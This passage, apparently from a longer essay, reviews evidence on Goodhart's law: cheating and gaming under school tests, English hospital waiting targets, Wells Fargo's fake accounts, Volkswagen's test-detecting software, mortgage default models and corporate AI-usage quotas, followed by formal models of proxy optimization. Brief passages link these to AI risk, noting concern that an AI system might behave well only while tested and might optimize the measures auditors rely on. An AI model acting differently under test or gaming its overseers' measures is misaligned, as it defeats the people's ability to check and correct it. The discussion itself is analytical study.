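In 2011, state investigators reported that they had found cheating in 44 of the 56 Atlanta schools they examined. They named 178 teachers and principals, of whom about 80 had confessed. At one school, teachers took the answer sheets to a colleague's house over a weekend and corrected the students' answers. In 2015 a jury convicted 11 former district employees of racketeering.

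Correcting a child's answer sheet teaches the child nothing, so cheating is level 2 at best. It reaches level 3 when a child misses out on extra help because of a false score. That must have happened to some pupils in Atlanta, though the count of altered answers doesn't show how many.

Schools can also raise the number of pupils who pass without teaching anyone badly. Officials usually judged them by the share of pupils above a pass mark, which gave teachers no reason to help a child who would pass anyway or one who never would. A teacher quoted in Neal and Schanzenbach's presentation of this research recalled, "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass." The staff then crossed off the children who would have passed if tested the next day, and concentrated on the rest.

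*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) measured the effect in Chicago under two reforms, the district's own in 1996 and the federal No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect in 2002 and required every state to test its pupils and penalize schools that fell short. The study compared pupils tested after each reform with earlier pupils who had started from similar scores. Reading and math scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle but not among the weakest, and the evidence of gains among the strongest was mixed. The programs set different pass marks for different grades and years, and Neal and Schanzenbach think teachers shifted their attention accordingly.

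The gains were on the high-stakes tests, so some of them may be inflated. If they are mostly real, the policy is level 1 for pupils in the middle and level 2 for the weakest, whose scores didn't rise even though the law, by its name, was supposed to help them.

### What pupils gained

Deming and Jennings (2012), in *Long-Run Impact of School Accountability On Educational Attainment and Earnings*, point out that a decade of research had shown that high-stakes testing both raises scores and leads to gaming. Neither finding shows whether the testing leaves pupils better off.

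Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob partly answered this question in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011). The law's effect is hard to isolate because it applied everywhere. According to Education Next's *What To Do About NCLB*, 44 states already had some form of test-based accountability before the law, but not all of those systems had consequences for schools. Dee and Jacob compared states where the law first introduced consequences with states that already had them, using NAEP scores, which are hard to inflate. They found that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade math scores by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation, enough to move a median pupil to about the 59th percentile. They also found some gains in eighth-grade math, mostly among weaker pupils, and none in fourth-grade reading.

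In Texas, too, math improved while reading did not. A common explanation is that children learn math almost entirely at school but learn much of their reading at home, so schools have less influence over reading. If that is right, a target should do more good where the people under pressure can change the result. Where they can't, they can respond only by raising the score without improving what it measures.

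The most telling audit measure is what happened to pupils years later. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes and colleagues followed pupils from Texas public high schools in the 1990s into adulthood. The state kept raising the pass rate a school needed to avoid a Low Performing rating, so a school could be safe one year and in danger the next with much the same kind of pupils. The researchers could therefore compare pupils at similar schools under more and less pressure.

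Pupils at schools that risked the bottom rating did better on the state test, and years later they were more likely to have gone to college and to have finished a four-year degree. At 25 they earned roughly 1% more, a modest gain but one the schools could not have faked. Schools trying to reach a higher rating produced no overall benefit, and their lowest-scoring pupils did much worse in education and earnings. Those schools seem to have placed many weak pupils in special education, which kept those pupils' scores out of the schools' results.

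Klein and colleagues found the gains reported by this same testing system, in the same decade, very unreliable. Although the measure was badly inflated, it did some pupils lasting good and harmed others, depending on which threshold their school was near. The first group is level 1 and the second is level 3. No one could have distinguished the two groups of schools using only their TAAS scores.

The Welsh government removed a target for schools at the start of the 2000s when it stopped publishing league tables of their exam results, while England kept its tables. *A natural experiment in school accountability* (Burgess, Wilson and Worth, 2010) compares how results changed in the two countries. Pupils in Wales fell behind similar pupils in England by about two grades each in the GCSE exams, taken at about 16, which is like getting a C instead of a B in two subjects. Schools in the top quarter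 of the tables showed no effect, while Tes, in *Abolishing league tables impacts results*, reports a fall of three grades in the worst-performing quarter and the greatest damage in schools with the most poor pupils. According to the University of Bristol's *Raising school attainment and informing parent choice*, publicity for the research helped persuade Wales to reverse the policy in 2011.

But Burgess and colleagues measured the effect in GCSE grades, the same grades the tables published. Some of the difference could therefore come from English schools getting better at exams rather than Welsh schools getting worse at teaching. However, outside examiners mark the exams, and pupils need the grades for jobs and further study whatever the tables show. The English tables look like level 1, though this is less certain than it is for the Texas earnings.

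### Four hours in an emergency department

In the early 2000s the English health service gave each hospital an annual rating of up to three stars that summarized about 50 targets. The government published the ratings, and managers could lose their jobs over a bad one. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this system "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet planning. From 2004, one of its best-known targets required hospitals to treat and discharge, admit or transfer 98% of emergency department patients within four hours of arrival. The government later lowered the figure to 95% (NBER, *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*).

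Reported waits fell quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in the department. By the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did, although more people were coming in. The audit measure was a survey of patients. In 2002–03, 139 of the 158 hospital organizations reported dealing with 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in the survey remembered being out that fast. Two years later the official figure was 96% and the survey figure 77%. Patients can misjudge how long they waited, but faulty memory is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 20 points. The survey figure also improved by eight points in two years, so the progress was real, though the official figure exaggerated it.

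Bevan and Hood list several ways in which hospitals met the target or one of its neighbors:

- Staff let waits run up to the limit, so that departures bunched at four hours.
- Managers brought in extra doctors and nurses, or canceled planned operations, during the weeks in which the government measured performance.
- Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until a doctor could see them within four hours of coming in. Ambulances stuck in these queues couldn't answer other calls.
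- A separate target limited the time a patient could wait on a trolley for a bed. Some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

Other targets led to similar gaming. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" their response times. Recorded arrivals spiked just inside eight minutes, with hardly any just after. Some services were also suspected of moving their depots from the countryside into towns, where more calls were within reach.

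The most harmful example was at a large hospital's eye clinic. It met its target for new patients by canceling and postponing follow-up appointments, which didn't count toward any target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years, a grave and permanent harm to them. For the clinic as a whole, that is level 3, unless the faster first appointments saved the sight of more people than lost it because of the delays.

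Bevan and Hood could not say how common this gaming was, because nobody systematically audited the figures. Hospitals supplied much of the data on which the government rated them. Bevan and Hood suggest this "audit hole" may have been deliberate, since ministers wanted good numbers as much as managers did, a situation similar to that of the local party bosses who protected Soviet factory directors. In the few studies they could find, between 7% and 33% of organizations had gamed a target.

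In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman tested the suspicions about the four-hour target with data from all 155 English hospital trusts, the bodies that run the hospitals. They found that waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence for any of the harmful side effects that critics had predicted. Some of the disagreement with Bevan and Hood is due to timing, since Bevan and Hood's evidence runs only to 2004. Data for whole hospitals may also be too coarse to reveal a trick that affects a few patients near the limit.

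*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) uses hospital records to show that far more patients leave the emergency department just before the four-hour mark than a smooth curve would predict. These extra patients would otherwise have left later, so their number indicates how much the target shortened stays. Affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the department. Doctors also gave them more treatment and admitted more of them to a ward, which counts as leaving the department. Critics had warned about extra admissions, because admitting someone only to stop the clock wastes a bed.

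Yet deaths among the affected patients fell by 14%. If 30 in every 1,000 such patients would have died without the target, about 26 died with it. Some hospitals may have falsified their times, which would mean part of the surplus wasn't real. But falsifying times doesn't prevent deaths, so it is unlikely to explain the fall.

It is less clear why fewer people died. Gruber and colleagues found that deaths fell most in the groups whose waits had fallen most, and not in those where admissions had risen most, so they credit the shorter waits. They caution in an article for the economics website VoxEU that this comparison doesn't prove cause. A study of official records by Jones and colleagues also links long waits to deaths. It found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission to a ward was delayed until six to eight hours after they arrived. *Long delays to admission in emergency departments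 cause higher mortality* (Black, 2022) relies on that study to defend the target, which health officials were then planning to abolish. The target survived, though the government set lower interim thresholds.

Other countries copied the idea. New Zealand set a six-hour target, and researchers reported fewer deaths and fewer patients leaving before their care was complete, with little change in admission rates, according to the Health Research Council of New Zealand. Staff in at least four health districts also gamed the target by stopping the clock early or recording patients as discharged to short-stay units that existed only on paper. In Australia, a four-hour rule eased overcrowding, but a study of 16 hospitals did not settle whether fewer patients died within 30 days, Open Forum reports.

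The four-hour target is the clearest level 1 case in this record. Hospitals gamed it in many ways, but it probably still saved lives. This may be partly because the proxy was so close to the goal. Patients want a shorter wait for its own sake, and most of the easy ways to shorten the recorded wait also shorten the real one. A higher test score has no such value to a child who hasn't learned the material.

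Targets for planned operations had a similar effect. In March 2003 England reported almost nobody waiting more than a year for admission, compared with 10% of the waiting list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. The University of Bristol's *The success of ‘naming and shaming’* describes how English hospitals achieved this partly by concentrating each year on the patients who were about to breach the limit, at the expense of people who had waited much less time. Treating the longest waits first is fair if everyone is equally ill, but it can harm patients who are sicker and have waited less time.

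### Stafford Hospital

Between 2005 and early 2009, patients were badly neglected at Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust in the English Midlands. Relatives said food and water were left out of reach, and one family said a patient had gone a month without a bath or shower. Newspapers reported that between 400 and 1,200 more patients had died than expected. Robert Francis, the lawyer who led two inquiries into the hospital, warned that such statistics could not show how many deaths were avoidable.

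Francis blamed targets only in part for the suffering at Stafford, which people often cite as proof of what targets do. In his covering letter to the 2013 report, which HFMA's *The Francis report* summarizes, he wrote that the suffering was primarily caused by the failure of the trust's board to listen to patients, correct deficiencies and tackle a culture that tolerated poor standards. He added that this failure was "in part" the result of a focus on national access targets, balancing the budget and winning foundation status, which would give the trust more independence from government. There is some evidence of harm from targets in the emergency department, where inspectors found that doctors had left seriously ill patients to deal with minor cases that were about to miss the four-hour target.

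The BBC's *Stafford Hospital report* also emphasizes the board's decision to cut costs to win foundation status. That status was itself a kind of target, since a trust had to show sound finances to earn it, and cutting nurses improved the finances. So it is fair to hold targets partly responsible, provided the financial ones are included. The four-hour rule alone can't explain Stafford, because every other English hospital with an emergency department worked under it and very few failed in this way.

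If targets contributed to the neglect at Stafford, the case is level 4, though a careless board might have neglected its patients without any targets. The neglect also lasted a long time for a hospital in a rich democracy with inspectors and a free press. In Parallel Parliament's *Francis Report* (2014), a record of a debate in Parliament, the health secretary says the system failed to detect or deal with the problems for "a shocking total of four years". Patients and some of the staff complained throughout.

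### How often a gamed target still helps

In most of the schools and hospitals that researchers have measured well, performance improved, but by less than the reported results suggested. Math teaching got better under American testing, English patients spent less time in emergency departments and fewer of them died, and Welsh results fell after Wales stopped publishing school league tables. Inflation with a net gain is therefore the most common outcome here, with level 2 a fairly close second because reading barely improved. Outright harm was less common and fell mostly on people whose results didn't count, such as the Texas pupils moved into special education and the eye patients waiting for follow-up appointments. An average can improve while these people do worse, and the target gives no one a reason to look for them.

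This sample may understate the harm that targets do. Researchers could study these targets because the governments involved kept good records and let outsiders see them, and such governments are probably more careful in other ways too. The studies also tend to track outcomes that are easy to measure, such as deaths and earnings, and would miss a loss of curiosity or a subject that schools quietly stopped teaching.

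Still, Hanson and Garfinkel can reasonably count these cases in their favor. Thousands of teachers and managers had strong incentives to game a crude measure, and many did, yet the typical pupil or patient was no worse off and often better off. Christiano would have to reply that the audit measures were informative because nobody was optimizing NAEP and a hospital can't easily conceal a death. In his scenario, AI systems would also be optimizing the measures auditors rely on.

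## Sales quotas, emissions tests and credit scores

In some businesses, people have already manipulated the measures auditors use as well as their own targets. Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo changed customers' contact details so that nobody could survey them, and Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that kept the exhaust clean only during an official test. Most gaming in companies is more ordinary and harms the company itself.

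### Discounts at the end of the quarter

Firms that sell expensive software to other businesses usually pay their salespeople a commission rate that rises steeply with the quarter's sales. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2013), a post on a managerial economics blog, gives a typical scale. The rate is 2% at $100,000 in sales, 5% at $500,000, 8% at $1 million and 25% at $8 million.

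The scale rewards selling more, but it also rewards moving sales from one quarter to another. Suppose the rate applies to everything a saleswoman sells in the quarter. By late March she has sold $600,000 of software, and one more customer is ready to pay $500,000 in April. If the deals fall in separate quarters, she earns 5% on each, or $55,000. If she offers the second customer a 20% discount to sign in March, her sales for the quarter reach $1 million and she earns 8%, or $80,000. She gains $25,000, while her employer gives up $100,000 of the price and pays the extra commission.

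Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, measured how often this happened at a leading software vendor. The data covered close to 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, according to Kwak (2014) in *The Cost of Comp Plans*. Salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would raise their pay. Larkin estimates the mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8% of its revenue, and his checks suggest the vendor wasn't simply choosing to charge some customers less.

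This is a large loss from the timing of deals, and it fell on the company's owners while customers got lower prices. But the figure doesn't show that the company would have done better with flat salaries, since its best salespeople might have sold less or left. The case is probably level 1 on the severity scale. It had no dramatic end because nothing about it was secret. Kwak, who worked in the industry, writes that "tribal custom" governs its sales practices, and according to the 2013 blog post, virtually every software firm used commissions of this kind.

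Managers who are supposed to keep salespeople honest have quotas too. A manager whose team is just short of its quota has a personal reason to keep a poor performer and lower that person's target, even if that isn't best for the firm. Benson (2015), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, examined records from 244 firms and estimated that this motive explains 13 to 15% of both the quota changes and the retentions among poor performers.

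A bonus can also backfire. Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025), in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, ran a randomized trial at 294 car dealerships. Some received their sales bonus in advance and had to return it if they missed the target, while the rest received it afterward. Behavioral economists had predicted that people would work harder to avoid losing money they already had. The results were somewhat imprecise but strongly suggested that the advance bonuses did substantial harm, and Pierce and colleagues show that a stronger incentive to game can produce such harm. This outcome is level 3 when compared with an ordinary bonus.

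### Accounts that customers never opened

A vendor can see its own revenue, but at Wells Fargo customers bore the losses first, and many of them didn't know they had lost anything.

Wells Fargo's strategy was "cross-selling", or selling more products to existing customers. In 2012 the bank said of its approach, "We start with what the customer needs", but its proxy for meeting those needs was the number of products sold. It later admitted to misconduct in its branch business between 2002 and 2016, according to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*, which announced a settlement in February 2020. Under pressure to meet sales goals that the government called unrealistic, thousands of employees provided millions of accounts or products under false pretenses or without the customer's consent. They forged signatures, created PINs to activate debit cards nobody had requested,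 and moved customers' money into unauthorized accounts, a practice known inside the bank as "simulated funding".

Employees also replaced customers' contact details with false ones, which kept customers from finding out about the accounts and kept the bank from reaching them for satisfaction surveys. The bank used these surveys to audit employees' conduct, but the surveys could not reveal the problem once employees could choose who answered them.

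The senior managers of the branch business knew about the gaming by 2002. An internal investigator called it a "growing plague" in 2004, and another wrote in 2005 that it was "spiraling out of control". The managers accepted low-quality sales as part of doing business. They kept the sales model and told the bank's board that the trouble came from individual misconduct.

Outsiders eventually forced Wells Fargo to change. The *Los Angeles Times* described the pressure on branch staff in 2013, the city of Los Angeles sued in 2015, and in September 2016 the city and federal regulators fined the bank $185 million. Within weeks, the bank dropped its sales goals for branch staff. By 2020 it had paid billions more in fines (AP, 2020).

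The bank admitted that it had collected millions of dollars in fees and interest it had no right to, damaged some customers' credit ratings and misused their personal information. The 2020 settlement alone cost it $3 billion, including $500 million for investors. Shareholders therefore paid far more than the bank had gained from the improper charges, though some of the cross-selling was presumably genuine and profitable. The case is level 3, because many customers got worse service than they would have without a quota. It fits Grace's observation that companies can do a lot of harm without threatening everyone, but the harm stopped only after people outside the bank intervened.

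### Cleaner in the laboratory

In 2008 Volkswagen began selling a new generation of "clean diesel" cars in the United States. The cars won awards such as "Green Car of the Year", according to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Their software turned the emissions controls on properly only under test conditions. On the road the cars emitted up to 150 times as much pollution as comparable gasoline cars.

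Alexander and Schwandt (2022), in *The Impact of Car Pollution on Infant and Child Health*, used the fraud to study how exhaust affects children. They used vehicle registrations to compare places that received many of the cheating cars between 2008 and 2015 with places that received few. Because buyers believed the cars were clean, they had no reason to avoid neighborhoods with vulnerable children. A 10% increase in car exhaust due to the cheating raised the rate of low birth weight by 1.9% and the rate of acute asthma attacks among children by 8%.

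These are relative increases. If 800 of every 10,000 babies would otherwise have had a low birth weight, a 10% rise in exhaust would add about 15 more. That is a small risk for any one family, but the cars were on the road for years. The effects appeared across all income groups and even where the air had been fairly clean.

Volkswagen's engineers had no reason to wish harm on these children, whose health was not part of the test the engineers were working to pass. The cheating harmed the public, along with buyers who had wanted a clean car. The severity of the case depends on what would have happened without an emissions test. Volkswagen could then have sold the same engines openly, and the air would have been no better. But passing the test let it market the cars to people who cared about pollution, some of whom would otherwise have bought a gasoline car. Cleaner air was the regulators'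 goal, so if the false label put enough extra diesels on the road, the case is level 3. Lifelong damage to a child's health is as hard to undo as any harm at level 4.

The fraud ended because researchers measured the diesels' emissions on ordinary roads rather than in the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned the tests from researchers at West Virginia University, who used portable instruments and in 2014 reported emissions far above the legal limit. Regulators investigated the discrepancy, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what the software did. It later pleaded guilty to criminal charges and bought back or repaired most of the affected cars in the United States.

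People who worry that an AI system might behave well only while its developers are testing it sometimes cite this case. The behavior during testing is a good parallel, but human engineers designed this deception, and other people could eventually question them about it.

European carmakers used milder, mostly legal methods to beat a laboratory test. The European Union limits the average carbon dioxide rating of the new cars each company sells. The rating came from this test, and companies had a lot of freedom in how they prepared the car. They could, for example, tape over gaps in the bodywork to reduce drag. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2021) compared ratings with fuel use on the road and found "startling increases in gaming".

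According to an earlier draft of the study, the gap between laboratory and road fuel consumption grew after the policy began, until 2014 model-year cars used on average over 50% more fuel than their ratings indicated. The pattern was similar for every carmaker. About 65% of the apparent improvement in fuel economy since the policy began was false. So if a typical car's rating had improved from 7 liters per 100 kilometers to 5, its real consumption would have fallen by only about 0.7 liters.

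The draft puts the value of the missing emission cuts at $1.2 billion a year between 2010 and 2014, at $40 per ton of carbon dioxide, which implies about 30 million tons a year. Everyone affected by climate change bears that cost. Car buyers also burned more fuel than the label promised, but Reynaert and Sallee calculate that they were still better off overall. Gaming a test is cheaper than redesigning an engine, and competition led carmakers to pass on enough of the savings in lower prices to outweigh the cost to buyers of being misled. This result comes from a simulation, though it held across a wide range of assumptions.

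About a third of the improvement was real, so the fuel ratings are level 1. Drivers could see the gap between rated and actual fuel use whenever they filled the tank, and the European Union began replacing the test with a more realistic one in 2017. The openness of the gaming may have made it easier to tolerate than Volkswagen's, since neither buyers nor carmakers had much to gain from ending it.

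### What the default models missed

Until the 1990s, an American bank that made a risky mortgage loan often kept it, and lost money if the borrower stopped paying. Lenders then increasingly sold their loans to financial firms, which pooled thousands of them and sold investors a share of the payments, a practice called *securitization*. The investors never met the borrowers, so they relied on statistical models that predicted defaults from a few recorded facts, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house.

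Suppose two people apply for the same loan with the same credit score and the same deposit. One has a secure job, and the other expects to lose hers in the spring. If the bank will keep the loan, the loan officer has good reason to ask about work, and will turn the second applicant away or charge her more. If the bank will sell the loan, the answer doesn't affect the price, so the officer has little reason to ask. The two loans then look identical to investors and to the model, which learned how people with that score behaved in the years when officers still asked.

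Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, tested this on securitized subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit) between 1997 and 2006. As securitization spread, lenders came to base interest rates only on the variables they reported to investors, ignoring other information about who would repay. A default model fitted to the earlier loans then predicted too few defaults among the later ones. Its errors were largest for borrowers with low scores, small deposits or few documents to prove their income, the people a lender would have learned most about by talking to them.

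Rajan said in the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* that when lenders' incentives change, "the link between the data and predicted outcomes changes in a fundamental manner". Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued that a pattern estimated under one set of rules may not survive a change of rules. The British money supply stopped being a reliable guide for policy in the 1970s for much the same reason. Mortgage lenders, however, were deliberately aiming for good numbers, because a loan that looked good on the reported variables was easier to sell.

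A model fitted to fixed-rate subprime loans made in 2003 underpredicted defaults by roughly 40% among loans made in 2006. Changes in lenders' behavior probably explain only part of the error.

The evidence supports a much narrower claim than that Goodhart's law caused the financial crisis of 2008. Once American house prices fell, defaults rose about as much as research on mortgages would have predicted. Analysts had mostly failed to foresee how far prices would fall, and lenders' neglect of soft information doesn't directly explain that failure. Easy lending may have helped push prices up, but a study of default models can't show how much. Default models have also failed in periods with almost no private securitization. And a few hundred billion dollars of bad loans became a worldwide crisis because banks had borrowed heavily against them and depended on lenders who could withdraw their money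 overnight.

Gamed credit data made the riskiest American loans worse than they looked, and the crisis then multiplied the cost. The loans were a level 3 failure, since both investors and many borrowers would have done better if lenders had kept asking questions. The crisis as a whole was level 4, and the gaming was one of several causes. Rising defaults exposed the problem in 2007, too late for anyone who held the loans, and the market for new private subprime securities collapsed. In 2010 Congress required mortgage lenders to check that a borrower could repay.

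### A direct test of Goodhart's law

In most of these cases, researchers infer that a measure has gone bad because it disagrees with another measure. Courty and Marschke (2008) looked for the weakened link that Goodhart described in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*.

Their data came from a job-training program created by the Job Training Partnership Act. Barnow and Smith describe it as the main federal training program for disadvantaged people from 1982 to 1998. Local agencies ran the training, and the federal government paid them extra for good results on measures such as how many trainees had jobs when they left. The government wanted the training to improve people's prospects permanently, which takes much longer to observe.

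The test compares the link between the measure and the goal before and after the reward begins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the reward, an agency that placed 10 more trainees in every 100 in jobs also tended to raise trainees' later earnings by an extra $1,000 a year. If 10 more placements go with only $400 of extra earnings once the reward begins, agencies are probably finding ways to raise the placement rate that don't help trainees much. For instance, an agency might wait to record a trainee as finished until she happens to have a job. A draft of the paper, *A General Test of Gaming*, hypothesizes that if the correlation falls once the measure is rewarded, people are gaming it. Courty and Marschke found evidence consistent with that.

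The great advantage of this method is that nobody has to catch an agency cheating, since people who game a measure usually hide it. But it does need a good measure of the goal, and the link between the rewarded measure and the goal can weaken without any gaming. If the reward leads every agency to place nearly all its trainees, placement rates will hardly differ between agencies and so will predict less.

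A weaker link also doesn't show that trainees ended up worse off. The case could be anywhere from level 1 to level 3, and the taxpayers and trainees who would have borne any loss couldn't have known which level applied. Congress replaced the program in 1998 with one that also set performance targets.

### Quotas for using AI

The newest targets reward employees for using AI. Companies that had paid for AI tools worried that their staff weren't trying them, and some began counting *tokens*, the fragments of text that AI companies count to measure use. Employees soon began calling it "tokenmaxxing" to run up the count.

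At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by the tokens they used. Fortune (2026) reports that the total passed 60 trillion in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. The leaderboard went down two days after the press learned of it. Meta told Fortune that the employee had removed it without being asked.

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and tracked token use on internal leaderboards. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which draws on interviews by the *Financial Times*, describes staff setting AI agents to do unnecessary work to raise their totals. Amazon had said that the numbers didn't count in performance reviews, but one employee said, "Managers are looking at it." Gergely's *'Tokenmaxxing' as a weird new trend*, from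 a newsletter for software engineers, reports similar behavior at Microsoft and Salesforce.

Meta and Amazon soon dropped this tracking, according to a later report in Fortune, and an Amazon senior vice-president told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". In late October, Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026) reported that Amazon was telling its engineers to judge AI by what it did for customers and the business. The companies paid for the wasted computing, but nobody has published how much of it was waste. These cases are level 1 if the counting brought in people who would otherwise never have tried the tools, which DORA, a research program on software teams, thinks is possible. Otherwise they are expensive cases of level 2.

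*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence. It studied a medical device maker in China that gave about 5,000 office and sales staff an AI assistant in March 2025. By the end of the month, fewer than 15% had tried it. The chief executive's office then required everyone to send it at least 200 queries a month. Staff who missed the quota got a warning, and those who kept missing it faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. By the end of June, 59% had used the assistant.

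Gong and colleagues could read every query, and they found what one might expect:

- Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220.
- Staff sent more than twice as many queries per day in the last days of the month as in the first half.
- 31% of the queries either repeated an earlier one word for word or had nothing to do with work.

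Headquarters never looked at any of this. It halved the quota in July because staff complained that 200 queries took too long, and it announced the change in a memo so vague that some branches waited for further instructions. Nineteen branches switched at once, eight switched later in the year, and 15 were still enforcing the old quota in December. These delays gave the researchers something close to an experiment, since they could compare staff under the two quotas in the same month.

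After a branch switched, each staff member sent about 29 fewer queries a month, a fall of 30%. Repeated and off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop, and the number of useful queries barely changed. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. The sales result is less certain than the query counts because it covers just over 500 people in eight branches, but it held when the researchers left out each branch in turn. Salespeople may have had more time to sell, especially at the end of the month, or may have used the assistant better once they weren't trying to fill a quota.

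The 200-query rule took up employees' time and lost the company sales. It was a level 3 failure for the sales staff compared with a quota half as large. Gong and colleagues can't tell how it compares with having no quota, because the rule began in every branch on the same day.

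## Whether stronger optimization turns a gain into a loss

At the Chinese device maker, a quota of 200 queries a month led to lower sales than a quota of 100. The main theoretical dispute about proxies is whether that pattern is general. As pressure on a measure rises, progress toward the goal might continue, level off, or reverse. The first part of Christiano's scenario requires an eventual reversal, while Hanson expects losses to grow only in proportion to the work. Economists and computer scientists have built models that produce each result. The models differ mainly in what the agent can do and how the measure goes wrong.

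### A teacher with ten hours

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard economic model of this problem in 1991. In their model, a worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. A bonus for a measured task makes the worker do more of it but draws time and attention away from the rest. Holmström and Milgrom showed that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonus should be for any other task that competes with it for the worker's time. If the worker will do some of everything without a bonus, the best contract is sometimes a fixed salary, even though the employer could measure part of the work.

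George Baker added in 1992 that a measure can be closely related to the goal and still be a poor basis for pay. The actions that raise the measure must also raise the goal. The four-hour target in English emergency departments did well by this standard.

A small example shows how large the distortion can get. A teacher splits 10 hours between tested work (*t* hours) and everything else (*o* hours). The goal is what her pupils learn, 2√*t* + 2√*o*, so each extra hour of either adds less than the one before. The test measures only 2√*t*. She cares about the goal but the school rewards scores, so she maximizes the goal plus *b* times the measure. Her best choice is *t* = (1 + *b*)² × *o*.

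| Weight on the test (*b*) | Tested hours | Other hours | Measure | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 8.94 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 5.66 | 8.49 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 6.00 | 8.00 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 0 | 6.32 | 6.32 |

As the reward grows, the measure rises and the goal falls. But even an unlimited reward lowers the goal by only 29%, because at worst the teacher spends all her time on tested work, and her pupils learn something from that.

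A given *b* also reduces the goal by the same share however long the teacher works. With 40 hours instead of 10, for example, every measure and goal in the table doubles. At *b* = 2 the loss is about 11%, which the teacher could make up by working 12.5 hours instead of 10. Hanson's rule of proportional losses holds here as long as the reward doesn't get stronger as the agent becomes more capable.

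The table also starts with a teacher who works hard without a bonus. Another teacher might work only four hours without one, split evenly, and produce 5.66. If the bonus makes him work all ten hours, he produces at least 6.32, however unevenly he splits them. The bonus is then level 1 on the severity scale for him, but level 3 for the conscientious teacher. This difference may help explain why so many gamed targets in schools and hospitals still did some good.

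The limit on the loss depends on two assumptions. The first is that the teacher's hours are finite, so she can neglect untested work only until she has stopped doing it, and the second is that none of her options does any damage.

Suppose she could also humiliate pupils who do badly in practice tests. This takes no time, adds 0.5 to the measure and takes 3 off the goal. She will do it only if 0.5*b* is more than 3, which means *b* is above 6. At *b* = 5 the goal is 7.3, and a school that checked would find only some neglect of untested work. At *b* = 7 the goal is 4.1, and if she had ten such options, the goal would be about −23.

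Demski and Garrabrant (2019) warn in *Embedded Agency* that a proxy may show no sign of breaking down under weak optimization and then fail abruptly under strong optimization. They think Manheim and Garrabrant's four types of failure tend to appear in order as optimization gets stronger, first regressional, then causal, extremal and adversarial. So experience with mild failures may not prepare anyone for the later ones.

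The worst historical cases, such as the body counts in Colombia, fit the version of the model with harmful options. The strength of the reward affected whether soldiers murdered civilians, but the damage was so great because the act itself was so harmful.

### When the unmeasured part can keep falling

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turn this into a general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several features of the world, but a machine optimizes a proxy that includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, more of one feature eventually means less of another.

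Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy covers only revenue and engagement, and the other two can't fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two. The total is then 14.1, again a loss of 29%.

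The total rises at first, though, because the simulated system begins with plenty of diversity and well-being, and a little more revenue is worth losing a little diversity. Then the total levels off and falls below where it began. This happened with every pair of features that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried as a proxy.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually makes people worse off than any given level. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must always lead to something either impossible or bad, which is true, for example, when each feature matters less the more of it people already have. At least one feature outside the proxy must also be able to fall low enough.

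The proof assumes that nobody intervenes and that optimization continues without limit, and it gives no indication of how long the early gains would last. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that either of two changes would prevent the loss:

- The machine could leave everything outside the proxy as it was. A rise in the proxy is then a real gain, but someone has to work out how to protect features that nobody listed.
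- People could update the proxy regularly to include what they currently care about most. This reliably helps if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't stop them from changing the proxy.

Updating also requires people to see the true state of the world, which the model assumes they can do. Soviet planners often revised their targets, but they had to work from the factories' own reports. Christiano would probably deny that people will keep any of these advantages for long, so the theorem supports his view only if he is right about oversight.

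A proxy that is only slightly wrong can also do great damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that has to pass through an intermediate state to reach a goal with a large reward. After reaching the goal, the agent has to start again and wait a long time for another chance. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward one-twentieth as large as the goal's. The agent then gets the most reward by staying there, because a small reward at every step adds up to more than a large one now and then. It never reaches the goal, even though only the intermediate state has the wrong reward.

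### Picking the best of many

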